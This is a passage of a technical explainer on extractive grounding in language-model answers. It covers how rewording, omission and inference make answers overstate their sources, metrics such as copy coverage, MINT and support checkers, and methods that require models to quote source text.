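# Extractive grounding: keeping generated answers to the words of their sources, and what that costs

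## How answers come to say more than their sources

Extractive grounding is any method that makes a language model's answer consist of, contain or rest on exact spans of the documents it draws on. Developers use it to counter unsupported abstraction, in which a model rewords or condenses a document and adds a claim that the document does not support. The terms come from research on automatic summarization, where an extractive summary consists of words copied from the source, while an abstractive one uses its writer's own wording and may drop, combine or infer content.

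Many systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes the answer from passages fetched for the question. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) describe one such system in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. For each question, they collected the text of the top 50 Google results, cut it into snippets of about 1,000 characters, and kept the ten that a retrieval model ranked most relevant. They then gave those snippets, the question and a few worked examples to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which wrote the answer. A model's source passages are the text it receives in this way or that a user pastes in directly.

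The most widely read system of roughly this design is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims, and used a language model to check each claim against the pages its summary cited. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The study found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. In 2.7% of cases a cited page contradicted the claim, in 1.4% the cited pages conflicted with one another, and in 7.0% no cited page addressed the claim. For example, one summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although the cited pages described a flyby and ruled out lunar orbit. Some of the 7.0% may rest on text the crawler could not collect, such as the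 part of an article behind a paywall.

### How a model writes from a passage

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far (the question, the source passages and the part of the answer already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the step. If x stands for the question and passages and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

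P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The source passages affect the answer only by shifting the probabilities of each next token. Suppose a passage contains the words "hospitals may consider". Once the model has written "hospitals", the token "may" becomes likely, perhaps 60%. "Should" might still have a probability of 25%, because many sentences about hospitals in the training data continue that way. Ordinary generation has no rule that favours the copied token, so either can be chosen.

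The software can choose each token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a higher temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Evidence conflicts on whether less randomness keeps an answer closer to its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that the odds of an overbroad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied expressed certainty in newer models, found that greedy decoding changed it more often than sampling did, mostly upwards. The most probable token depends on the model's training as well as the passage, so it may not be the word the passage uses.

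### Rewording, dropping, combining and inferring

Abstraction covers several operations that can go wrong separately. *A comprehensive review of automatic text summarization techniques* (2023) traces one list of them to Jing and McKeown, who studied summaries written by people and found their authors merging sentences, rearranging syntax, paraphrasing and generalizing. For answers from source passages, four operations matter most: rewording, dropping, combining and inferring. An invented passage can serve for all of them:

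> Throughout 2023, researchers followed 340 night-shift nurses at two hospitals. Nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors than nurses who did not. Hospitals may consider offering a quiet room for naps. One of the two hospitals, Northgate, opened such a room in March 2024.

Replacing a source's words with others of about the same meaning can make a claim stronger. Changing "medication errors" to "mistakes with medication" does no harm, but rewording a suggestion as "Hospitals should offer a quiet room" turns it into a recommendation. Belem and colleagues measured such changes by asking five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. Averaged over the tasks, between 30.0% and 49.4% of a model's outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models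 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and a small Qwen model's paraphrase named the disease as the cause. Larger models also changed certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as newspaper copy, compared with 23.9% for news texts written by people, though those writers were not working to the same instructions. Certainty is hard to measure. The study's human annotators agreed with one another only weakly, and its automatic judge matched their average opinion somewhat better than a typical annotator did.

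Summaries are short because they leave things out, and most omissions do no harm. An answer about errors can leave out Northgate's new room. But "nurses who nap make fewer medication errors" omits the night shift, the two hospitals, the past tense and the word "reported", so it now covers all nurses and the errors they actually make. Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models, for three changes that broaden a claim: a statement about a specific or quantified group became one about a whole category, a past-tense result moved into the present, or a description became advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overbroad conclusion compared with a plain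 request. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the three changes are still useful things to look for. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that a broad statement can be sound when the evidence warrants it, but someone who asked only for a summary did not ask the model to make that judgement.

Combining merges material from several places. In a harmless example from Worledge and colleagues, one web page identifies Ganymede as the largest moon in the solar system and another gives its diameter, and a sentence about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon needs both. In the nurse example, "after nurses who napped reported fewer errors, Northgate opened a quiet room" uses only facts from the passage, but it also suggests that the hospital acted on the finding, which is not in the passage.

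Some inferences are safe. The study ended in 2023 and Northgate's room opened in March 2024, so the room cannot explain the result. "Naps reduce medication errors" is not a safe inference, because it turns an association into a cause. Nurses on quieter wards may simply have had more time to nap and fewer chances to make a mistake. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-level scale for the strength of such claims: no stated relationship, correlation ("X is associated with Y"), conditional causation ("X might cause Y under circumstance Z") and unqualified causation. The sentence about naps skips from the second level to the fourth.

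A model can also supplement the passage with material from its training. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, give the example of a company that asks a model about a job candidate and supplies the résumé. One response omits an important detail and underrates the candidate, while another overrates the candidate by adding something from the model's memory that is not in the résumé. Lee and colleagues require a grounded answer to use all the necessary content of its source and add nothing to it, so they count both responses as failures.

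How often each fault occurs depends on the material. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and attach exact quotes to their claims. Across all the models, 3,145 claims were not fully supported by their quotes. Of these, 2,725 added something the quotes did not support, 293 strengthened a recommendation, 115 widened the population, and 12 turned an association into a cause. The study checked claims only against the attached quotes, so many of the additions have support elsewhere in the guideline. The counts still suggest that additions are far more common than the subtler distortions, at least in guidelines, which consist largely of recommendations and contain few correlations that could be overstated.

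### Five kinds of answer

Worledge and colleagues sort answers into five kinds by how far their wording and content may depart from the quotes they cite. They define each kind by the relation that should hold between a sentence of the answer and its quotes. The table applies the five kinds to the question "Did the nurses who napped report fewer medication errors?" An arrow from quotes to answer (⇒) means the answer follows from the quotes, and a double arrow (⇔) means each follows from the other.

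| Kind of answer | Example | What a reader should be able to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors than nurses who did not. Hospitals may consider offering a quiet room for naps. | The answer is source text and nothing else (answer = quote). |
| Quoted | Yes, nurses who "napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors than nurses who did not". | Quotation marks set off exact words, used in keeping with their context. The few words outside them serve fluency (quotes ⇔ answer). |
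| Paraphrased | Nurses who took a nap in their breaks reported fewer mistakes with medication than nurses who took none. | New wording, same information: nothing lost, nothing added (quotes ⇔ answer). |
| Entailed | Yes, they did. | No more information than the quotes contain. The answer may drop details and draw conclusions that follow (quotes ⇒ answer). |
| Abstractive | Yes. A nap restores alertness, so nurses who take one make fewer mistakes. | Quotes support the cited claims only. Other claims may have no support. |

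A model's answer may not meet the definition of the kind it was meant to be. A paraphrase that changes "may" to "should", for example, is no longer a paraphrase. Quoted answers also contain some of the model's own words. In the version that Worledge and colleagues built, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks. When they had people rate all five kinds of answer, the more abstractive ones seemed more useful but were less completely supported.

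A yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is "grounded" hides differences in how the answer relates to its source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems a short report on a fictional company and asked for the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. The report contained the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One system returned only the figure, and another quoted it with the surrounding words. A third wrote that total revenue was "over $847 million", which follows from the report but is less precise. The last wrote that revenue "was US$ 847.2 million", which fits the question best but relies on "revenue" and "total revenue" meaning the same thing. All four answers would pass an ordinary check for support.

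Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling the kind of support instead: direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or support that depends on a further assumption. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat", the answer that an animal sat on the mat needs the assumption that cats are animals, which nobody will dispute. The question "Is Acme doing well?" is harder, because any answer needs a standard of doing well that the report may not contain. The proposal is based on a handful of examples, and Sarkar and colleagues concede that almost any inference can be described as needing a hidden premise, so the labels could multiply until annotators cannot apply them consistently. Even without the labels, the revenue example shows four different relations to one source sentence, some of which a reader would want to check more closely than others.

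### Faithfulness, truth and the case for copying

An answer is faithful if its source passages support every claim it makes. *MAM-AI* (2026), which presents a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, divides unfaithful claims into contradictions, such as a wrong dose, and unsupported additions. Its developers tested for both by giving models the correct guideline passages, which ruled out failed searches as a cause.

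Faithfulness differs from truth. If the nurses in the invented study misreported their errors, an exact copy of the finding repeats the mistake. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about clinical guidelines, where an outdated guideline can fully support a claim and an unsupported claim can be correct. Oumi, an AI startup, examined Google's AI Overviews and found them accurate about nine times in ten. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved between the versions running on Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully back rose from 37% to 56%. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 11.0% that Xu and colleagues report, because Oumi counts whole answers and Xu and colleagues count single claims, about thirteen to a summary. One unsupported claim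 is enough to mean that a whole answer is not fully backed.

Extractive grounding aims at faithfulness, and the case for it is short:

1. A verbatim span, meaning a continuous stretch of text that appears word for word in a source passage, adds no wording to that passage.
2. A span that adds no wording adds no claim.
3. So an answer that consists entirely of verbatim spans can go wrong only through the selection of spans and their arrangement.

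The opening premise is true by definition, and a program can check it by comparing strings. If the rest of the argument holds, the gain is large, because a copied span cannot contain any of the rewording described above. Worledge and colleagues point out that someone checking an exact quote only has to make sure it keeps its original context, while someone checking a paraphrase must also judge the rewriting.

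An answer can copy a sentence exactly and still say more than its source, because part of a sentence's meaning depends on the sentences around it. Quoting "Hospitals may consider offering a quiet room for naps" would mislead if the next line of the passage reported that the researchers had since withdrawn the suggestion. Words added between exact quotes can also introduce a claim, as when an answer joins two quotes with "so" and implies a causal link that neither source passage supports.

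## Measuring copying, support and fluency

Researchers measure copying, support and fluency separately. An exact quotation can still mislead, so counting copied words does not show whether the sources support an answer, and neither measure shows whether the answer reads well. Copying is the easiest to measure, because a program can count it by comparing strings. Support and fluency require judgement from people or another model.

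### Counting copied words

The standard measures of copying come from research on news summaries. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million summaries that staff at 38 publications had written for their own articles. They measured how much each summary copied by having a program mark the copied fragments. The program starts at the summary's first word and finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the article. It marks that run as a fragment and continues with the word after it. A word that occurs nowhere in the article counts as new, and a single shared word is a fragment of length one.

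*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) applies the resulting two measures to answers written by language models. If |A| is the number of words in the answer and |f| the length of a fragment, then

copy coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) / |A|

copy density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) / |A|

Coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie in copied fragments. Density squares the fragment lengths, so long copied runs count for more than scattered words. The table applies both to the invented passage about night-shift nurses, which contains the sentence "Nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors than nurses who did not."

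| Answer | Fragment lengths | Copy coverage | Copy density | Novel word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who napped during their shifts reported fewer medication mistakes. | 5 and 3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3 of 9 |
| Overall, nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer mistakes. | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Nurses who did not reported fewer medication errors. | 4 and 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 of 7 |

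The answer about shifts has ten words, eight of them copied in runs of five and three. Its coverage is (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 and its density is (25 + 9) / 10 = 3.4. The answer that begins with "Overall" also copies eight words out of ten, but in a single run, so its density is 64 / 10 = 6.4.

The last column counts novel n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and it is novel if it does not appear in the source. Studies usually report the share of single words, pairs and triples that are novel. A high share means the writer used mostly new wording.

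The last answer in the table reverses the finding, even though all of its words are copied. Grusky and colleagues introduced density partly because copied words in a new order can express ideas that are not in the article. Here density does not reveal the error either, since the reversed answer has a higher density than the one about shifts.

Other measures differ mainly in how long a match must be to count. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, classify whole sentences. They ignore matches shorter than five words and call a sentence copied if the remaining matches cover at least half of it, and authored otherwise. By this rule, the reversed answer is authored because its two fragments are only four words long. The other two answers in the table are copied.

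Small edits can also hide copying. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a 15-word sentence about a court that reserved its verdict. Changing "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that" leaves only four of its twelve four-word sequences matching the source, although 13 of its 15 words remain in their original order. Their score, MINT, therefore combines the copied shares of one- to four-word sequences with the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. MINT is 0% for sentences copied whole and in order, and rises towards 100% as the wording becomes independent of the source.

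### Checking whether the source supports a sentence

A support checker is a model that estimates whether a set of passages supports a sentence. The checker that Pham and colleagues use in training takes the passages and one sentence of the answer, and returns a probability between 0 and 1. A sentence counts as supported if its probability is at least 0.5, and the answer's faithfulness score is the share of supported sentences. An answer with four sentences, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.30, would score 0.75.

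Earlier checkers used different methods to test whether a source supports a generated sentence. Entailment models learn from pairs of sentences to predict whether one follows from the other. FactCC is a classifier trained on source sentences altered by rule. DAE (dependency arc entailment) tests each grammatical link between two words, such as that between a verb and its subject.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) uses questions to check whether the source supports a generated sentence. The program hides a name or noun phrase in the sentence, one model writes a question that the hidden phrase answers, and another model answers that question from the source. If its answer differs from the hidden phrase, the sentence gets a lower score. For example, one generated sentence named Dean Marney and Steven Reid as the footballers who could return for a match. When asked who might return along with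 Reid, the second model found Ross Wallace in the article, not Marney.

Scores from this reading test correlated with human judgements at 0.32 on CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles with bullet-point summaries, and at 0.26 on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Both correlations are low, but none of the other automatic measures in the comparison correlated significantly with human judgements on XSum. The answering model behaved correctly on only 78 of 100 sampled questions, and a correct answer loses marks if it words a name differently.

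Factuality metrics do best when surface features are enough to predict the human verdict. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, a 2024 evaluation, shows this with a small classifier that uses only features such as word overlap. Every metric tested did best on the summaries whose human verdict this classifier could predict, and even the stronger metrics struggled on the rest.

Checkers that rely on word overlap favour copied wording. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), lexical overlap bias was the most common error on LLM-AggreFact, a general benchmark for checkers, at 5.3% of all examples, followed by failure to combine evidence at 4.6%. A checker with overlap bias could easily accept the reversed sentence about the nurses. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, excessive caution was more common, accounting for 41.4% of errors. The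 checker rejected claims unless the source stated every component explicitly.

Scores can also change when the facts stay the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that rewriting summaries, for example by paraphrasing or simplifying them, changed their scores even though it rarely introduced contradictions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports mislabelled and ambiguous examples in the benchmarks used to test checkers, and provides one collection with corrected labels and another with only the ambiguous cases. A difference of a point or two between checkers may therefore mean little.

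A faithfulness score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In an example from Pham and colleagues, an answer to a question about a song includes the sentence "The song was released", which passes the check but tells the reader nothing.

### Measuring fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For an answer of T tokens to which the scoring model assigns the overall probability P,

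perplexity = P^(−1/T)

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* measures fluency by perplexity. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. If every token has a probability of one quarter, perplexity is 4.

Because perplexity is an average, it can miss a bad join between two spans, the typical fault of copied answers. Suppose an answer of 40 tokens has a perplexity of 4, and a clumsy join lowers the probability of one token from a quarter to one in a thousand. Perplexity rises only to about 4.6, although a reader would stumble at that point. Perplexity can also be high for good text. A sentence copied from a clinical guideline may be full of drug names that the scoring model finds improbable, even though a clinician wrote it. If the scoring model is also given the guideline, the same sentence becomes very easy to predict. Perplexities are therefore comparable only when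 the scoring model and the context it is given are the same.

ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference answer, usually written by a person. It finds the longest series of words that the two share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference is "Dozing on breaks was linked to fewer drug errors." The accurate copied answer "Nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors" shares three words with it and scores 6/19, or 0.32. The false answer "Dozing on breaks was linked to more drug errors" shares eight and scores 16/18, or 0.89. The copied answer scores lower because its wording differs more from the reference.

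Wan and Bansal (2022) point out in *FACTPEGASUS* that when a reference summary contains an unsupported claim, a generated summary that leaves the claim out gets a lower ROUGE score than one that repeats it. They cite an estimate that about 70% of the reference summaries in XSum contain such claims.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity between word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words in their context. It can match "mistakes" with "errors", but its score reflects shared topics as well as shared meaning. Durmus and colleagues found that a sentence about a list of the year's best trees scored 83% against a source sentence about the rarity of the black poplar. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) warns that text with high overlap or similarity scores can still be factually wrong.

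MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human ones. It converts the texts into embeddings, groups similar ones together, and compares how the two collections are distributed across the groups. It cannot score a single answer, and it does not use the source passages. A low score for copied answers may only mean that guideline prose differs in style from the human answers in the comparison.

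Human ratings are the most direct evidence of fluency, provided that raters judge it separately from other qualities. Durmus and colleagues first asked whether a sentence made sense, because their annotators could not agree on whether nonsense was faithful. Dreyer and colleagues had raters compare ordinary CNN/DM summaries with versions that copied less. Raters found the less copied version more coherent in 39.2% of cases and the ordinary one in 36.7%, with the rest tied. They also found the less copied version more informative, by 46.5% to 36.5%. ROUGE-L changed little, from 41.0 to 41.5.

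Some definitions of good writing count copying as a fault. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) defines "expressiveness" to include the ability to work information into a reply without copying source text, so a verbatim answer cannot do well by that standard even if it is clear.

### More faithful, or only more copied?

A system can raise its faithfulness score by copying more, without writing any better. Suppose a checker accepts 98% of copied sentences and 90% of those the system writes itself. A system that copies one sentence in five scores 91.6%. If it copies four in five, it scores 96.4%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before. Summarization researchers encountered this problem several years before it arose for answers generated from retrieved passages.

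Durmus and colleagues collected sentences from several summarization models trained on CNN/DM or XSum, left out exact copies, and asked people whether the source supported the rest. One model that could copy words from its source scored 70% for support when trained on CNN/DM and 40% when trained on XSum, where summaries use far more new wording. BERTSUM, which builds on a pretrained language model, scored 95% and 61%, respectively.

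New wording went with more errors overall, but BERTSUM, a better model, was also an exception. On CNN/DM, 39% of the three-word sequences in its rated sentences were new, compared with 13% for the copying model, yet it scored 25 points higher on faithfulness.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a baseline for separating the two effects. They used Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They sorted the training examples by the copy coverage of the human headlines, split them into quarters, and trained a separate version of the same model on each quarter. They trained another version, the ordinary model, on all the examples. For 200 articles, three annotators then judged whether each generated headline was faithful.

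The four models trained on quarters of the training data form a trade-off curve, which shows how much faithfulness to expect from a change in copying alone. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it lies above the curve. The expected values in the table come from straight lines between neighbouring models.

| Model | Copy coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Expected from the curve (%) | Difference |
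|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 | | |
| Trained on the next quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | | |
| Trained on the quarter after that | 73.6 | 86.7 | | |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | | |
| Ordinary model | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

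Loss Truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and DAE-based training learns only from words that the DAE checker accepts. Both methods scored three to four points higher than the ordinary model on faithfulness, but the gain doesn't look like progress once their extra copying is taken into account. The selector takes the headlines from the four quarter-trained models, discards those that a retrained FactCC rejects, and keeps the one with the most new wording. It copied less than the ordinary model and was slightly more faithful.

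With 600 judgements per system, a difference of 0.6 points is about four judgements, so Loss Truncation is best described as on the curve. A further test measured the room for improvement by using human verdicts to choose among the same four headlines. Of the resulting judgements, 98.0% were favourable at a coverage of only 63.6%, so for nearly every article at least one of the models had written a faithful headline.

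Dreyer and colleagues varied copying in a single trained model by changing how it generated text. During generation they multiplied the probability of a summary by a discount for each copied fragment f:

discount(f) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

The setting h is the fragment length at which the discount equals one half. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the summary's probability. A run of eight divides it by 16, while two separate runs of four divide it only by 4. A smaller h discourages copying more strongly and inverting the discount rewards it, but neither forbids any word.

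They applied it to four versions of a model, one trained on CNN/DM, one on XSum, and two on different forms of Multi-News, a dataset with several articles per summary. The settings produced 17 sets of summaries, and raters judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per set. On CNN/DM, the share of factual sentences fell from 94.8% to 76.7% as the MINT score rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. The model and the articles stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that rewording itself causes errors.

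The amount of rewording explained only part of the difference in factuality. At a MINT score of 50%, the CNN/DM model was 84.4% factual and the XSum model 56.7%, according to the trend lines. This is likely because a model trained on summaries with unsupported claims learns to produce such claims.

To compare systems that reword to different degrees, Dreyer and colleagues also propose an abstractiveness-adjusted score:

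adjusted score = (2 × factuality + MINT) / 3

The ordinary CNN/DM model was 91.2% factual with a MINT score of 17.6%, for an adjusted score of 66.7. Under the strongest pressure against copying, it was only 76.7% factual, but its adjusted score rose to 74.7. That ranking makes sense if new wording is valuable in itself, as many summarization researchers assume. It is a poor guide for anyone choosing a system to answer from clinical guidelines, who would be unlikely to accept 14 more factual errors per hundred sentences in exchange for newer wording. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting is correct in advance. Their trade-off curve avoids the need to choose one by comparing systems at the same level of copying.

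Wan and Bansal's model, FactPEGASUS, scored above that curve. In the first stage of training, the model reconstructs sentences that are important to a document and consistent with the rest of it. In the next stage, a program edits the training summaries, removing or replacing names and numbers that do not appear in the documents. The model also learns to tell correct summaries from versions with the wrong names.

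Wan and Bansal tested the model using the same Gigaword examples and human rating form as Ladhak and colleagues, and it was more faithful than the curve predicts for its level of copying. On XSum, raters found 39.7% of its summaries factual, against 24.7% for a comparable standard model. Automatic checks gave weaker evidence on Gigaword. The FactCC score rose from 55.7 to 60.0 compared with the standard model, but the DAE-type checker found no fewer errors, so the case for a real gain there rests mostly on the human ratings.

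### Whether the trade-off persists

Current models no longer copy by default as the early summarizers did. *Not too long do read* (2025) examines very short summaries of scientific abstracts. Of the models tested, gpt-oss and Llama 4 used the most new wording, with about 93% of the longest word sequences counted not appearing in the abstract. Human writers used even more new wording. In the FEQA study, only about 7% of the copying model's three-word sequences on CNN/DM were new.

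Pushing current models towards the source still seems to help a little. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raised the score of any token that would complete a word pair found in the source. In tests on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this changed 7% to 15% of token choices. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced fewer of the new words and phrases that human summarizers had used.

Annotators compared 50 pairs of its summaries and found the adjusted version more faithful in nine, less faithful in four and equally faithful in the rest. They saw no difference in readability in any pair. Chance could easily produce nine wins against four losses, though Iyer and Caragea call the gain in faithfulness significant. They did not test whether the gain was larger than the extra copying alone would bring.

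Pham and colleagues provide the larger body of evidence, from four models with up to 9 billion parameters. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more received higher faithfulness scores for every model and dataset. Authored sentences lacked support two to four times as often as copied ones. But training could reduce copying and improve support at the same time. When Pham and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B only for supported sentences of its own, its copy share fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of its authored sentences without support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%.

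So the trade-off still tends to hold, but a model's training affects how steep it is. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* reports that it is more pronounced in smaller models, so it is unclear how much of it remains in the strongest ones. Models much larger than those Pham and colleagues trained still make errors when they reword text, such as the changes in certainty that Belem and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.7. Their study compared kinds of rewriting but did not vary the amount of copying, so it cannot show how many of those changes more copying would have prevented.

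## Asking and training models to quote

The simplest method of extractive grounding is to tell a model in the prompt to quote, then have a program search the source passages for each quote. If the passages do not contain a quote, the program can reject the answer, ask again or send the case to a person. The instruction only makes copying more likely, so any guarantee that the quotes appear in the sources comes from the search.

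### Requiring a quote

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested how this requirement changes a model's answers. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. A model could abstain by answering "unclear". One prompt asked only for a label, and the other also asked for a quote from the abstract. Each model answered each prompt three times per trial. People with access to the full papers supplied the correct labels.

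The checking program ignored differences in spacing and any quotation marks around the quote. Otherwise it accepted only a continuous string from the abstract, so a quote that skipped a few words failed.

| Without a quote → with a quote | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority of three runs (%) | 78.5 → 77.5 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 78.5 → 72.5 |
| Macro-F1 of the answers given | 0.910 → 0.916 | 0.933 → 0.945 | 0.828 → 0.777 |
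| Abstentions (%) | 13.8 → 15.7 | 0.2 → 2.2 | 3.8 → 5.5 |
| Unusable output (%) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 5.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| Agreement between runs (kappa) | 0.969 → 0.967 | 0.891 → 0.829 | 0.905 → 0.928 |

Macro-F1 is the average of four scores, one for each label, that account for both missed trials and wrong assignments. Kappa is 1 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

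Only Claude's drop in accuracy was statistically significant. The accuracy figures appear to count abstentions as errors, but Claude's extra abstentions account for less than two of the six points, so most of the drop must come from wrong labels. Across the models, most errors involved trials that admitted both groups of patients, which the models usually labelled "metastatic". An abstract may mention the two groups in separate places, but the prompt allowed only one continuous quote. Windisch and colleagues suggest that this rule may have hurt some models more than others, but they did not test this. Some abstracts also leave out the answer. For seven trials, only the full paper showed that patients with localized disease could take part.

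All three models abstained about two percentage points more often when they had to quote. The change is small but in a useful direction, because models tend to answer when they should not. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models with and without the necessary evidence and found that most faithfulness errors came from answering when the evidence was missing.

The models rarely misquoted. When they included a quote, it was exact 96% to 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 gave an exact quote in 83.3% of its runs and the other two models did so in 91.2% of theirs, but most of the remaining runs were abstentions, which needed no quote. Results were similar on clinical guidelines, where most of the fourteen models Zhang and colleagues tested attached exact quotes to over 90% of their claims.

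An exact quote can still be poor evidence. Windisch and colleagues gave a second model each label and its quote, without the abstract, and asked whether the quote supported the label. The answer was yes for 48.0% to 78.8% of predictions, depending on the pair of models. Keeping only those predictions raised Claude's macro-F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, but discarded more than a quarter of its predictions. The quotes also varied when the models repeated the task. Those from GPT-5.2 and Claude shared about 90% of their words, but Gemini's shared only 66%, even though its labels were fairly stable.

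The order of the output may be part of the problem. The prompt asked for the label first and then the quote. A model writes from left to right, so the quote cannot influence the label unless the model has already reasoned about the evidence.

### Choosing spans before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method that selects the evidence before writing the answer. The method could be applied, for example, to the invented passage about night-shift nurses and the question "What did the study find about naps, and has either hospital opened a room for them?"

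1. **Select.** The model lists the spans that bear on the question, and a program looks for each one in the documents and drops any it cannot find. Here the model might choose "Nurses who napped during their breaks reported fewer medication errors than nurses who did not" and "Northgate, opened such a room in March 2024".
2. **Plan.** The model sorts the spans into groups and puts the groups in order, one group for each sentence of the answer. The finding goes into the first group and Northgate's room into the second.
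3. **Write.** The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written. If C is the next group and s₁ to sᵢ are the earlier sentences, it looks for the next sentence s with the highest probability P(s | s₁, …, sᵢ, C).

Each sentence then cites the spans in its group. The model can use its own words, so the answer doesn't have to quote the spans that support it. The model is also given the text around the spans, so it can tell what "such a room" means. In a test on 113 sentences, about 30% were more cohesive when the model was given the sentences before them.

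Slobodkin and colleagues compared the method with ALCE, a prompt that makes a model cite whole documents as it writes. Both used Google's Gemini, and the tested version of the new method planned and wrote in one call. In question answering, raters found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of the new method's sentences, compared with 87.6% of ALCE's. The raters took 35 seconds to check an answer from the new method and 59 seconds to check one from ALCE. Both methods scored 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, but the new method scored slightly lower for helpfulness, at 4.5 compared with 4.7.

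Results for summaries of several documents were mixed. Checking time fell from 47 seconds to 22, but the share of fully supported sentences also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%. ALCE had an advantage here because it cited about 844 tokens per sentence, compared with only 75 for the new method. Of the 109 sentences raters judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were usually in the same source sentence or the one next to it. Narrow citations save reading time but can leave out a detail that the answer uses. The method is also slower than writing an answer in one go because it calls the model several times.

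### Making the answer mostly source text

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues make the answer itself consist mostly of copied text. The idea came from a pattern in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six models in which annotators marked every span that contradicted the source passages or added to them. Long and colleagues measured copy coverage and copy density in the answers to 839 everyday questions and found that models that copied more had fewer marked spans per hundred words.

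They then wrote three prompting schemes that increase copying:

- **CP-Order** has the model extract every relevant sentence word for word and put the sentences in a sensible order. It adds no new wording.
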